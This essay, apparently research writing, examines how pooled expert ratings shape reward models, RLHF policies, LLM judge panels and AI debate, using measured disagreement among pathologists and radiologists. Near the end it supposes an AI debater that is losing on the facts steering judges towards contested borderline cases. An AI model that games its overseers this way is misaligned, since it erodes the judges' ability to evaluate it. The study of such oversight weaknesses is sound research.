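Suppose 100 pathologists compare "operate" with "wait" for the same patient, and 60 choose "operate". Training adjusts the scores until the predicted share matches the observed one. If d is the gap between the two scores, then

e^d / (e^d + 1) = 0.6, so d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The gap would be the same if a single pathologist thought the case was nearly balanced and chose "operate" six times out of ten. The reward model therefore can't distinguish a close call from a firm disagreement between two schools, unless the developer also records who made each choice.

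At this point the score still reflects the split, but the split disappears when the developer trains a system to maximise the score. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers, one preferred by 51% of raters and the other by 49%. The first gets a slightly higher score, so a system that maximises its expected score gives that answer every time.

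Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is the system as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and a number β sets its strength. The best policy under this penalty gives each answer y with a probability proportional to

(probability of y under the reference model) × e^(r(y)/β)

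If the reference model gives both answers equally often, a 60/40 split makes the majority's answer 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, that ratio is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so the system gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

| Split among raters | Score gap | Majority's answer, β = 1 | Majority's answer, β = 0.1 | Majority's answer, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 100% |
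| 60/40 | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | 100% |
| 75/25 | 1.10 | 75% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 90/10 | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.9% | 100% |

The system reproduces the raters' split only when β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. But when Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two language models, they found that the models often gave nearly all the probability to one answer in the pair, perhaps because a longer answer is much less likely to be produced word for word. If raters split 60/40 and the reference model gives the minority's answer 90% of the time, the trained system gives the majority's answer only 14% of the time with β = 1, but 87% of the time with β = 0.1. The same split can therefore favour either side, depending on β and on the probabilities the reference model gave the answers before any expert rated them.

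Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which rewards variety so that the system gives each answer as often as the reward model predicts people prefer it. In tests on the same two models, a version of this method reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%. Matching preferences in this way makes sense for a request like "suggest a drink", where 60% coffee and 40% tea is a good outcome. But a system that recommended surgery to a random 60% of identical patients would satisfy neither school of doctors, and no patient would learn that the doctors disagree.

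### Three options and a Borda count

With more than two options, the majority doesn't always win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when the ratings depend on something it isn't told, which they call hidden context. This could be the rater's identity, mood or criteria. They proved that the learned scores rank the options by their Borda count, which for an option a is

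BC(a) = the average, over all options b, of the share of raters who prefer a to b

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any option any score. The Borda count is also a voting rule. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to their second choice and none to their last.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show how this can make the majority's preferred option lose, using an example of five people who rank three colours. Five doctors assessing a borderline tumour could produce the same rankings. Three would operate and two would monitor the patient, so operating wins three to two when these are the only options. The doctors then consider a third option, monitoring with less frequent tests, which all five rank just below ordinary monitoring.

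| | Three doctors | Two doctors | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | 2 points each | 0 points each | 6 |
| Monitor | 1 point each | 2 points each | 7 |
| Monitor less often | 0 points each | 1 point each | 2 |

Monitoring now wins, though nobody has changed their mind about operating. A system trained on these comparisons would recommend monitoring, against the first choice of three of the five doctors. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this sensitivity to similar options as a clone effect. In reward modelling, the AI system usually generates the options that raters compare, so a system that happens to write many variants of one recommendation could change which recommendation wins.

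The result has some merit, because monitoring is nobody's last choice and a group may prefer an option everyone can accept to one that two members rank last. But a developer would have to decide to settle medical disputes this way, and few people who collect pairwise ratings think of themselves as choosing a voting rule.

The three doctors can also get the result they want by misreporting their preferences. If they rank ordinary monitoring last, it drops to four points, and operating wins with six. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters generally have an incentive to misreport. This incentive matters most for experts who know their ratings will train a system they care about.

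The Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 50, mentioning it benefits users by 9.2 units on average but loses 80% of the comparisons.

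Pooled comparisons rank options by their average value to the raters if each rater's departures from the average are random, follow the same distribution for every option and are independent between options. Slips and passing moods may come close to meeting these conditions, but differences between schools of thought violate independence, because a doctor who especially fears missed cancers will value operating more than average and monitoring less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average values from pairwise choices alone, even with unlimited data, because the choices record what each rater prefers but not by how much.

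The researchers tested pooling on a public set of ratings of chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers then gave reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful. A model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, one trained only on the harmlessness ratings did so in 4%, and a pooled model trained on both did so in 25%. The pooled model was also slightly worse than the helpfulness model at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary questions (68% against 73%). Its scores did not reliably match either group's standard, though both standards were sensible.

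Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend replacing the Borda count with a rule called a maximal lottery. It picks the option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random with carefully set odds. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares how far each rule can fall short of the best average outcome. When raters' choices closely follow their own interests, the worst case for the Borda count is at least about twice as bad as for a training method that approximates maximal lotteries. Adding the monitoring option also wouldn't change the lottery's result, and it would still recommend operating, the majority's choice. But when only two options are available, it gives the majority's choice every time, as a system without a penalty does, so it doesn't help the 40%.

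### Five questions in a row

The effect of pooling grows when one system's answers help people to judge the next. Suppose a chain of systems settles five questions on the way to a recommendation, such as whether a pattern of cells counts as abnormal and how much a small risk of spread should matter. Experts split 60/40 on each question, and the system learns the majority's answer each time. If the experts' views on the five questions are independent, the share who agree with all five answers is

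0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078

or about 8%. With ten such questions it would be 0.6%. With five questions that split 90/10, it would be 59%.

This calculation depends on several assumptions, the most important being that an expert's views on different questions are independent. If the same 60% form the majority on every question, all of them agree with the whole set of answers. At the other extreme, if every expert is in the minority on exactly two of the five questions, nobody agrees with the whole set. Real professions are probably somewhere in between, since people who trained together tend to share several views.

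The calculation also assumes that the human judges accept the answers from earlier stages. An expert who looks at the original slide could reject the assistant's reading and judge the next system by their own. But the chain saves labour only if people stop rechecking the earlier work. Finally, the calculation assumes that experts don't change their minds after seeing the assistant's answer. If they do, more of them will agree with the system, though perhaps only because it persuaded them.

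Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible sets of answers, and under these assumptions the majority's set is the most popular, so the 8% figure doesn't mean that the system chose badly. The average expert agrees with three of the five answers. But a doctor who receives the recommendation sees perhaps a summary with it, and no sign that most colleagues would have answered at least one of the questions differently.

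This differs from the accumulation of errors that worried Leike and colleagues, because every answer may be defensible. It is also hard to fix with one of the remedies they suggest. A group of systems can expose mistakes that only some of them make, but systems trained on the same pooled ratings would all learn the same majority answers.

### When a vote makes judges more accurate

An expert panel has one clear advantage over a single judge, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each judge is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is right when all three judges are right or exactly two are:

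P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges vote independently, the majority is right 84% of the time when each judge is right 75% of the time, but only 47% of the time when each is right 48% of the time. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if each judge is right more than half the time, and zero if each is right less than half the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct answer the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. The theorem can therefore support a vote on whether a slide shows cancer, but not a vote between the two doctors who agree on a 20% risk and disagree about operating, because p, the probability that a voter is correct, has no meaning there. A vote may still be a fair way to settle their dispute, but it won't make the answer more accurate.

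Independence is the other weak point. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) write that voters "notoriously" violate it, and they prove a more modest theorem in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. Suppose one slide in eight misleads every pathologist, and their mistakes on the remaining slides are independent. Each pathologist is still right 75% of the time overall. A panel of three is right 83% of the time, hardly worse than Condorcet's 84%. A panel of nine is right 87% of the time, where independent judges would reach 95%, and no panel can do better than 87.5%. Shared mistakes therefore take away most of the benefit of enlarging a panel.

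Researchers have measured this most thoroughly in panels of language models, which developers use as cheap substitutes for human judges. They often report the effective number of judges. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, then

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On the main set of 1,000 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. Asking the models to reason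 step by step made their errors more alike. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies.

When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of questions. But Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 human annotators, who were divided on many of the questions, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. This can't explain the whole effect, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 judges on the questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of ten human annotators are worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 judges, assuming that the annotators are interchangeable.

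More accurate judges can be less independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five weaker models, each with two prompts, were equivalent to 3.5.

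The effective number of judges is not enough on its own for choosing a panel. Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models had an effective number of 3.8 and scored 91.5% by majority vote, while the three leading models scored 93.3%. The effective number is more useful for deciding how much confidence to put in the judges' agreement. When Hossain and colleagues compared preferred with rejected answers in samples of 100 pairs, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of samples, compared with 52% for a test that allowed for shared errors.

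Asking the same model several times helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this with Qwen3 models on deliberately misleading comparisons and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. For independent judges who are each right 46.3% of the time, Condorcet's formula predicts a fall to about 44% with three votes. The repeated votes were too alike to change accuracy much in either direction.

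An average correlation can also hide a group of judges who share the same errors. Hossain and colleagues planted shared errors in their panels and found that when a smaller group of judges had a common weakness, the average correlation could fall even as the majority's verdicts became less reliable. They got better results in such cases by prioritizing verdicts with support from outside the group. A different rule worked better when most of the panel shared the errors, so they used a small set of trusted examples to choose between rules. On eight outside sets of factual questions, this procedure chose a plain majority vote every time. A hospital could do something similar for slides whose diagnosis a later test can settle, but it would have no trusted examples for a dispute over where to draw the line between two grades.

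### Voting on the findings or on the treatment

Even when each judge is consistent, a panel's majority votes can contradict each other. Suppose three pathologists agree that a skin growth needs a wide operation if, and only if, its cells look malignant and have grown into the deeper skin. They examine the same growth and reach these views:

| | Cells look malignant | Growth into deeper skin | Wide operation |
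|---|---|---|---|
| Pathologist A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pathologist B | Yes | No | No |
| Pathologist C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each finding, and everyone accepts the rule. Together these imply that the patient should have the operation, yet a majority votes against it. Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, and philosophers call it the discursive dilemma.

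The panel can vote on each finding and let those results determine whether to operate, or it can vote once on the operation itself. If each finding has a true answer, and each pathologist independently gets each finding right 75% of the time, the two procedures lead to different mistakes.

| What is true of the growth | Right decision if the panel votes on findings | Right decision if it votes on the operation |
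|---|---|---|
| Both findings present | 71% | 59% |
| Only one present | 87% | 91% |
| Neither present | 98% | 99% |

Voting on the findings catches more of the growths that need an operation, but it also leads to more recommendations for unnecessary operations. The better procedure therefore depends on how common such growths are and how bad each mistake is, which is what the two doctors disagreed about. When both findings are present, the two procedures give opposite results 12% of the time, so such conflicts would not be rare in a busy clinic.

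Recursive reward modelling requires a choice between these procedures, though developers may make it without noticing. If a developer trains one system to recognise malignant cells, another to recognise growth into the deeper skin, and a third to combine their answers, the result resembles a vote on the findings. If pathologists rate the final recommendation directly, the result resembles a vote on the operation. With the same three pathologists, the first design would recommend surgery and the second would advise against it. In the chain of five 60/40 questions, if treatment requires a yes to all five and the majority says yes to each, the chain would recommend a treatment that only 8% of the experts would individually recommend.

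Leike and colleagues worry that the user might leave something out when dividing up an evaluation, but the pathologists left nothing out and still cast conflicting votes.

*Judgment Aggregation* recounts how the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit turned the dilemma into an impossibility theorem. Roughly, no voting rule can accept every consistent combination of individual views, count all judges equally, treat every question in the same way and always return consistent answers. Using the findings to decide about the operation gives up equal treatment of the questions, because the panel's votes on the operation no longer count.

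The conflict can't arise, however, if the experts differ in only one respect. Suppose we can line up an odd number of pathologists from most to least cautious so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the majority's answers are that person's answers, which are consistent. This might describe doctors who differ only in how much they fear a missed cancer, but it doesn't describe the three pathologists in the example, because B is strictest about growth into the deeper skin and C is strictest about malignant cells.

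## Pathologists reading the same slides

So far, splits such as 60/40 have been assumptions. Several research teams have measured actual splits by giving many pathologists the same slides and counting their answers. The pathologists usually agreed on clearly harmless or clearly cancerous cases but split on those in between, often at the point where the treatment changes.

### Breast biopsies

For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) recruited 115 pathologists from eight American states to read 240 breast biopsies. The diagnoses fell into four categories. The mildest was benign tissue without atypia. The second was atypia, which means that some cells look abnormal. It isn't cancer but raises the risk of it. The third was ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells fill the milk ducts without breaking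 out of them. The fourth was invasive cancer, in which the cells have broken out.

The researchers drew the biopsies at random from 19,498 on file in New Hampshire and Vermont, but deliberately oversampled some kinds. Atypia and DCIS each made up 30% of the biopsies they used, while atypia makes up 4% to 10% of ordinary breast biopsies. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (Oster, Carney and colleagues, 2013) explains that these diagnoses are less common and harder to make, and that disagreements about them affect treatment. The researchers also oversampled women in their forties and women with dense breasts, because they expected more disagreement there. Within each category they rejected biopsies almost entirely for practical reasons, such as too little tissue on the slide, so they did not pick out textbook examples.

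Three internationally known breast pathologists set the reference standard. Reading alone, they agreed on 180 of the 240 biopsies, and they settled the other 60 by discussion. Each participant then read 60 of the 240 biopsies, one slide per biopsy, knowing only the woman's age and the type of biopsy. Participants could take as long as they liked, but they had no shared definitions, no extra stains and no colleague to ask.

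Of their 6,900 readings, 5,194 matched the panel's diagnosis, a concordance of 75.3%.

| Panel's final diagnosis | Biopsies | Participants who agreed | Chose a more serious category | Chose a less serious category | Panel members' own first readings that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 72 | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 73 | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
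| Invasive cancer | 23 | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |

On one slide that the panel called atypia, 13 of 27 participants agreed, nine saw benign tissue and five saw DCIS. Depending on the pathologist, the same woman might have gone home reassured, been monitored more closely or had surgery.

Most disagreements were small. Of the 1,706 readings that differed from the panel's diagnosis, 88% were only one category away, and 84% involved atypia, as either the panel's diagnosis or the participant's. Participants called the tissue benign in only three of the 663 readings of invasive cancer.

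But the panel may not have been right. Elmore and colleagues note there is no evidence that its categories predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' do. When the researchers replaced the panel's answer with the participants' most common one in 17 disputed cases, the results changed little.

### Skin biopsies

Pathologists disagree more about moles and melanomas. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) had 187 pathologists from ten states each read 48 skin biopsies from a set of 240, for a total of 8,976 readings. Three experienced skin pathologists set the reference standard. As in the breast study, participants saw one slide per case and had no shared definitions.

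The pathologists could choose from 56 diagnostic terms, and the average slide received ten different ones. One slide received 18 different terms from 36 pathologists. Many of these terms lead to the same treatment, so the researchers grouped them into five classes, each with a suggested treatment for a growth that reaches the edge of the biopsy.

| Class | Example | Suggested treatment | Share of test cases | Share of ordinary cases | Readings that matched the panel |
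|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Common mole | None | 10% | 83.1% | 92% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | Remove with a margin under 5 mm | 15% | 8.3% | 25% |
| III | Melanoma confined to the outer skin | Remove with a margin of 5 mm to 1 cm | 25% | 4.5% | 40% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | Remove with a margin of at least 1 cm | 24% | 2.2% | 43% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | As for class IV, perhaps with a lymph node biopsy and drugs | 25% | 1.9% | 72% |

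Overall, 52% of the readings matched the panel's class. Two participants who read the same slide agreed on its class 55% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.42. Some of this disagreement comes from individual pathologists being inconsistent, since they often changed their own answers on a second reading.

But when participants disagreed with the panel, they usually chose a milder class. They put 63% of the panel's class II growths in class I. When the panel chose class III, 54% of readings were milder and only 6% were more serious. Slips would probably have been spread more evenly in both directions. It seems more likely that the three panel members needed less evidence to call a growth abnormal than most practising pathologists do. The panel members' own thresholds differed too. *Achieving consensus for the histopathologic diagnosis of melanocytic lesions* attributes 64.5% of their early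 disagreements with each other to this.

Elmore and colleagues also compared the readings with two other reference standards, the most common answer among the 74 participants with specialist skin training and the most common answer among all 187. Under either standard, more than 40% of the readings in each of classes II, III and IV still differed from the reference.

### From test sets to ordinary caseloads

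A test set rich in borderline cases overstates how often pathologists disagree in daily practice. To correct for this, one can multiply the concordance in each class by that class's share of ordinary cases. For the skin biopsies, this gives

(0.831 × 92%) + (0.083 × 25%) + (0.045 × 40%) + (0.022 × 43%) + (0.019 × 72%) ≈ 83%

Elmore and colleagues put the figure at 82.8%, using the mix of biopsies in a large American health plan. Only the mix of cases differs between the two calculations, not the pathologists' skill. The same kind of adjustment for American women in their fifties raises the figure for breast biopsies from 75% to about 92%.

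Trocchi, Ursin and colleagues (2012), in *Mammographic density and inter-observer variability of pathologic evaluation of core biopsies*, studied a caseload closer to an ordinary one. Two pathologists separately read biopsies from 695 women at a German hospital and chose the same category on a five-level scale for 85.5% of them. This also suggests that most readings in a normal week are uncontroversial, though it can't confirm the 92% estimate because the study had only two readers and used a different scale.

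Other features of the tests could have raised or lowered the disagreement they measured. In practice, a pathologist can look at more slides, order stains or ask a colleague, which should reduce disagreement. Oster and colleagues also warn that people may answer differently when they know they are taking a test. The test cases were not unusual, though. Of the 94 breast study participants who completed the follow-up teaching, 74% said they always or often saw cases like these at work.

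High overall agreement is also weak evidence that the rarer diagnoses are right. Elmore and colleagues estimate that the panel would confirm only 26% of the class II skin diagnoses made in ordinary practice, 35% of class III and 51% of class IV. Class I growths are so common that even if pathologists misclassify only a small share of them, those errors can outnumber the correct diagnoses of a rarer class. Among 1,000 ordinary biopsies, pathologists would assign class II to about 44 growths that the panel puts in class I, but to only about 20 of the 83 that the panel puts in class II. A patient told that a mole is moderately abnormal, a class II diagnosis, therefore can't rely much on the 83% figure.

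### Experts on melanoma

Most of the participants in these studies were not specialists in breast or skin pathology, which might explain the results. In *Discordance in the Histopathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma and Melanocytic Nevi*, Farmer, Gonin and Hanna (1996) tested eight pathologists chosen for their reputations and publications on melanoma. Each expert submitted five cases they considered "classic", meaning good enough to publish as an example of a particular diagnosis. The organisers selected 35 of these, added two of their own and sent all eight experts the same 37 slides. The experts labelled each growth benign, malignant or indeterminate.

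All eight experts agreed on 13 of the 37 cases, and seven of the eight agreed on another ten. On the remaining 14, at least two experts disagreed with the most common answer. One case split four against four between benign and malignant. Kappa was 0.50. Panel members had supplied at least 22 of the 24 disputed cases, thinking them classic examples. Farmer and colleagues did not know what later happened to the patients, so nobody knows which experts were right.

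The individual votes suggest two kinds of difference. One expert called 21 of the growths malignant and another called only ten. The 21 included all ten, so a difference in threshold could explain their disagreement about malignancy. But two other experts called almost the same number malignant, 17 and 18, and still gave opposite answers on seven growths, with each seeing cancer in some that the other considered benign. They can't both be placed on a single scale from cautious to relaxed, so the condition that keeps a panel's majority votes consistent may fail even among eight leading experts.

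These cases were few and hand-picked, and other researchers have found better agreement. *Agreement of dermatopathologists* (2012) concludes that expert skin pathologists agree well on growths that are difficult to assess in the clinic. But a growth that is hard to judge on the skin may be easy to judge under a microscope, and the article acknowledges that how cases entered the study may have biased the result.

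*Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* uses a fairer sample because eight German hospitals collected its 792 suspicious growths consecutively. The eight experts who read them reached a kappa of 0.70, well above the 0.50 reported in 1996. But their agreement depended heavily on how advanced the cancer was. They were unanimous on 81% of melanomas more than 4 mm thick, 22% of those up to 1 mm thick, and 14% of those that had not yet become invasive. One expert diagnosed non-invasive melanoma in 4.7% of the growths and another in 18.6%.

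For 72 growths, no more than four of the eight experts agreed on any diagnosis, so the researchers let the most experienced of them decide. This expert diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the others, and non-invasive melanoma less often. In the final dataset, which the researchers released partly for AI development, 37 of the 72 growths are labeled "invasive melanoma" and six "non-invasive melanoma". A system trained on these labels would learn one person's threshold in the cases where the experts were most divided.

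### Small differences at a treatment cut-off

Cutoffs between categories can produce disagreement even when experts see nearly the same thing. PD-L1 is a protein on the surface of some tumour cells, and doctors use it to decide which patients with advanced lung cancer should have immunotherapy. A pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells that carry it, and the treatment options depend on whether that estimate is below 1%, from 1% to 49%, or at least 50%.

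*Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm* (Hondelink, Hüyük and colleagues, 2021) reports how three lung specialists scored 199 tumours from routine care. Their scores differed by an average of only 8 percentage points, but all three put the tumour in the same treatment class in just 124 cases (62%). Scores of 70% and 78% lead to the same treatment options, while scores of 46% and 54% lead to different ones. A developer who collects only the treatment classes therefore can't tell whether two experts nearly agree or seriously disagree, which the percentages would show.

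The AI system that Hondelink and colleagues built put 79% of tumours in the same class as the specialists' average score, while two specialists agreed with each other 75% of the time. This doesn't show that the system was better than the specialists, because an average of three scores varies less than one person's score and is easier to agree with.

Pathologists also agree more often on questions where most tumours are clear cases. In *Clinical Value of RNA Sequencing–Based Classifiers*, three sets of readings of 405 breast tumours agreed 95% to 97% of the time on whether a tumour was positive for each of three standard markers, compared with 75% of the time on its grade.

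### Digital slides, new criteria and training

Many pathologists now read scanned slides on a screen. *Diagnostic concordance and discordance in digital pathology* pooled 24 comparisons of digital and glass slides and found 98.3% agreement, ignoring differences that did not matter clinically. In nearly all of these studies, the same pathologist read both versions, so the result shows that a screen can replace a microscope, but not that two pathologists will agree more when they both use a screen. In a breast study that *Lost in digitization* reviews, concordance on digital slides was 94% for invasive cancer and 37% for atypia, much the same pattern as on glass.

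El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, asked 13 breast specialists in Britain and Ireland to judge from digital slides whether ten biopsies showed atypia. All ten were hard cases on which a local group of pathologists had already failed to agree. The specialists were unanimous on two and split seven to six on another two, with an overall kappa of 0.22. The diagnosis matters to patients because, under British guidelines, a woman without atypia returns to routine screening, while a woman with it has a further procedure and, if that finds no cancer, annual mammograms for five years.

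It is less clear whether better criteria help. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* cites a test in which 16 experts sorted 48 growths into the five skin classes, with weighted kappas of 0.70 and 0.72. These are much higher than the 0.42 among the 187 pathologists, but weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, and the readers were all experts. The comparison can't show how much the classes helped because the same people didn't read the same slides under both the old and new criteria.

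Training has had mixed results. Gomes, Porto and colleagues (2014), in *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, cite a tutorial that raised agreement among trainees on one kind of breast atypia from a kappa of 0.39 to 0.60. Hondelink and colleagues cite a study in which an hour's training did not improve PD-L1 scoring. A tutorial can raise agreement by teaching everyone the same threshold, even a badly chosen one.

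Experience seems to help somewhat. In the breast study by Elmore and colleagues, pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel 80% of the time, compared with 72% for those who read fewer than five. *Interobserver variability in histopathologic diagnosis* (2026) links specialist certification to better agreement on skin growths, but finds significant variability. Gomes and colleagues compared the original reports on 610 Brazilian breast cases with a specialist's second opinion. The specialist confirmed only 31 of 74 diagnoses of one common form of atypia. These cases were probably harder than average, because doctors had sent them for review.

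At one of the German hospitals in the melanoma study, pathologists' diagnoses matched the expert panel's in 94% of cases, compared with 81% to 83% at the five other hospitals with enough cases to compare. This hospital requires two people to check every melanoma diagnosis and routinely uses special stains on suspicious growths. It also often examines doubtful growths with a laser microscope before surgery. The second reader and extra information are plausible reasons for the difference, but the comparison can't separate the effects of these measures or rule out that the hospital had easier cases.

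These studies show no clear trend over time. Their kappas run from 0.22 for ten notoriously difficult biopsies to 0.70 for an unselected series, and the choice of cases probably explains more of that range than the year or the technology does.

### Borderline cases in debates and pooled ratings

Debate relies on breaking a question down until the judge can settle what is left. The specialists in the study by El Sheikh and colleagues were already considering very small details, such as whether the cells had lost their orderly alignment. Some treated the loss of alignment as a sign of atypia, and others as a sign against it. Two AI debaters could therefore agree on what the cells look like and still get opposite verdicts from two qualified judges, so breaking a question down doesn't always reduce disagreement.

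The ordinary caseload may also be the wrong guide to how often this would happen. People mainly need debate for cases they find hard, and a debater who is losing on the facts has a reason to steer towards a boundary where judges split. The leaf questions could then be more like the skin test set, where 52% of readings matched the panel, than like the clinic, where about 83% would. How far trained debaters would shift the mix this way is an empirical question.

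Pooling ratings works only if the most common answer is the one the system should learn. For the skin growths that the panel put in class II, practising pathologists most often chose class I, which needs no further treatment. A reward model trained on their ratings would mostly learn to leave these growths alone, while one trained on the panel's labels would learn to recommend a second, narrow operation. Condorcet's argument for larger panels doesn't resolve the disagreement, because nobody has shown which group is right about these growths.

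## Radiologists and dermatologists reading the same images

Unlike pathologists, who examine tissue that another doctor has already chosen to remove, radiologists usually have to find the abnormality themselves. They then classify it and decide whether it needs action, and they can disagree at each step. Dermatologists working from photographs often list several possible diagnoses because the image isn't enough to determine which is correct.

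### Finding lung nodules

Seven academic centres and eight imaging companies assembled LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans from 1,010 patients. Its readers looked for nodules, small spots in the lung that may be early cancers. According to *An Appraisal of Lung Nodules Automatic Classification Algorithms for CT Images*, four experienced radiologists first marked each scan alone, then each saw the other three's marks next to their own and made a final decision, with no obligation to agree. The marks were anonymous, according to *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules*, so nobody could defer to a senior colleague.

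The second round helps show whether a radiologist left out a spot by oversight or by judgment. A radiologist who overlooked it the first time now sees a colleague's mark on it and can add their own. One who still leaves it out probably thinks it isn't a nodule, or is smaller than 3 mm, the size at which radiologists had to draw an outline. The remaining disagreements are therefore less likely to be oversights, though a hurried reader could miss the same spot twice.

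Without a second round, even good readers would often disagree. If four radiologists each independently find 80% of the nodules, about 41% (0.8⁴) will be marked by all four and 99.8% by at least one. Seeing each other's marks in a second round should narrow this gap, but it won't close it if the radiologists have different ideas of what a nodule is.

LIDC-IDRI includes all four radiologists' final marks, so a developer who trains a system on the scans has to decide how many radiologists must mark a spot for it to count as a nodule. A threshold of one rewards the system for flagging spots that three radiologists rejected, while a threshold of four penalizes it for flagging spots that three accepted.

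### Judging breast density

Dense breast tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour. Radiologists usually judge density by eye, using the four categories of the BI-RADS reporting system, and call a breast "dense" if it falls in the top two. They don't have to find anything to rate density, so the task mostly tests where each radiologist sets the boundaries between categories.

*Qualitative Versus Quantitative Mammographic Breast Density Assessment* summarises a 2016 study in which Sprague and colleagues compared 83 radiologists from three American health networks. The median radiologist called 38.7% of mammograms dense, but individual rates ranged from 6.3% to 84.5%. The radiologists were not all reading the same women's mammograms, so differences between their patients could explain some of the spread, though they seem unlikely to explain most of a range this wide.

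Repeat examinations give a better idea of how much the reader matters. When the same radiologist assessed a woman's breast density again, after 1.2 years on average, the classification changed between "dense" and "not dense" for 10% of women. When a different radiologist did the second assessment, it changed for 17.2%. The 10% includes both inconsistency in the same radiologist's judgments and real changes in the breast. The additional seven percentage points probably come mostly from the change of reader.

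In *Comparing Visually Assessed BI-RADS Breast Density and Automated Volumetric Breast Density Software*, three radiologists scored breast density in the same 992 women, so differences between their scores can't be due to differences between patients. Each radiologist also scored 250 mammograms twice.

| | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called dense (top two categories) | 41.5% | 38.0% | 45.4% |
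| Called extremely dense (top category) | 12.2% | 5.5% | 17.9% |
| Chose the same category twice | 78.4% | 84.8% | 62.8% |
| Chose the same side of the "dense" line twice | 88.4% | 95.6% | 86.4% |

The three radiologists called similar shares of women dense, but the third put 178 women in the top category and the second only 55. The third therefore rated at least 123 women "extremely dense" whom the second did not. The third also chose a different category on 37% of repeat readings, but inconsistency alone wouldn't make one reader choose the top category three times as often as another. Their thresholds probably differ too, and whether this matters depends on which boundary between categories decides a woman's care.

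### Scoring prostate scans

Radiologists who read prostate MRI scans combine finding and classifying in a single score, PI-RADS, which runs from 1 to 5. A higher score means a significant cancer is more likely. In *Expected impact of MRI-related interreader variability on ProScreen prostate cancer screening trial*, radiologists reported a lesion with a score of 3 or more in 75% of cases on average, but one radiologist did so in 57% and another in 93%. For scores of 4 or 5, the range was 48% to 75%.

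A comparison with pathology showed that some radiologists' reports were more informative than others'. The positive likelihood ratio is how many times as often a radiologist reports a lesion in men with cancer as in men without it. For scores of 3 or more, it ranged from 1.1 to 4.0. If half the men had cancer, a report from the radiologist with the lowest ratio would raise the probability of cancer to 52%, and one from the radiologist with the highest would raise it to 80%.

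*An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1*, published in 2026, reports much better agreement among three radiologists, with a kappa of 0.75. But the three would have sent very different numbers of healthy men for further tests.

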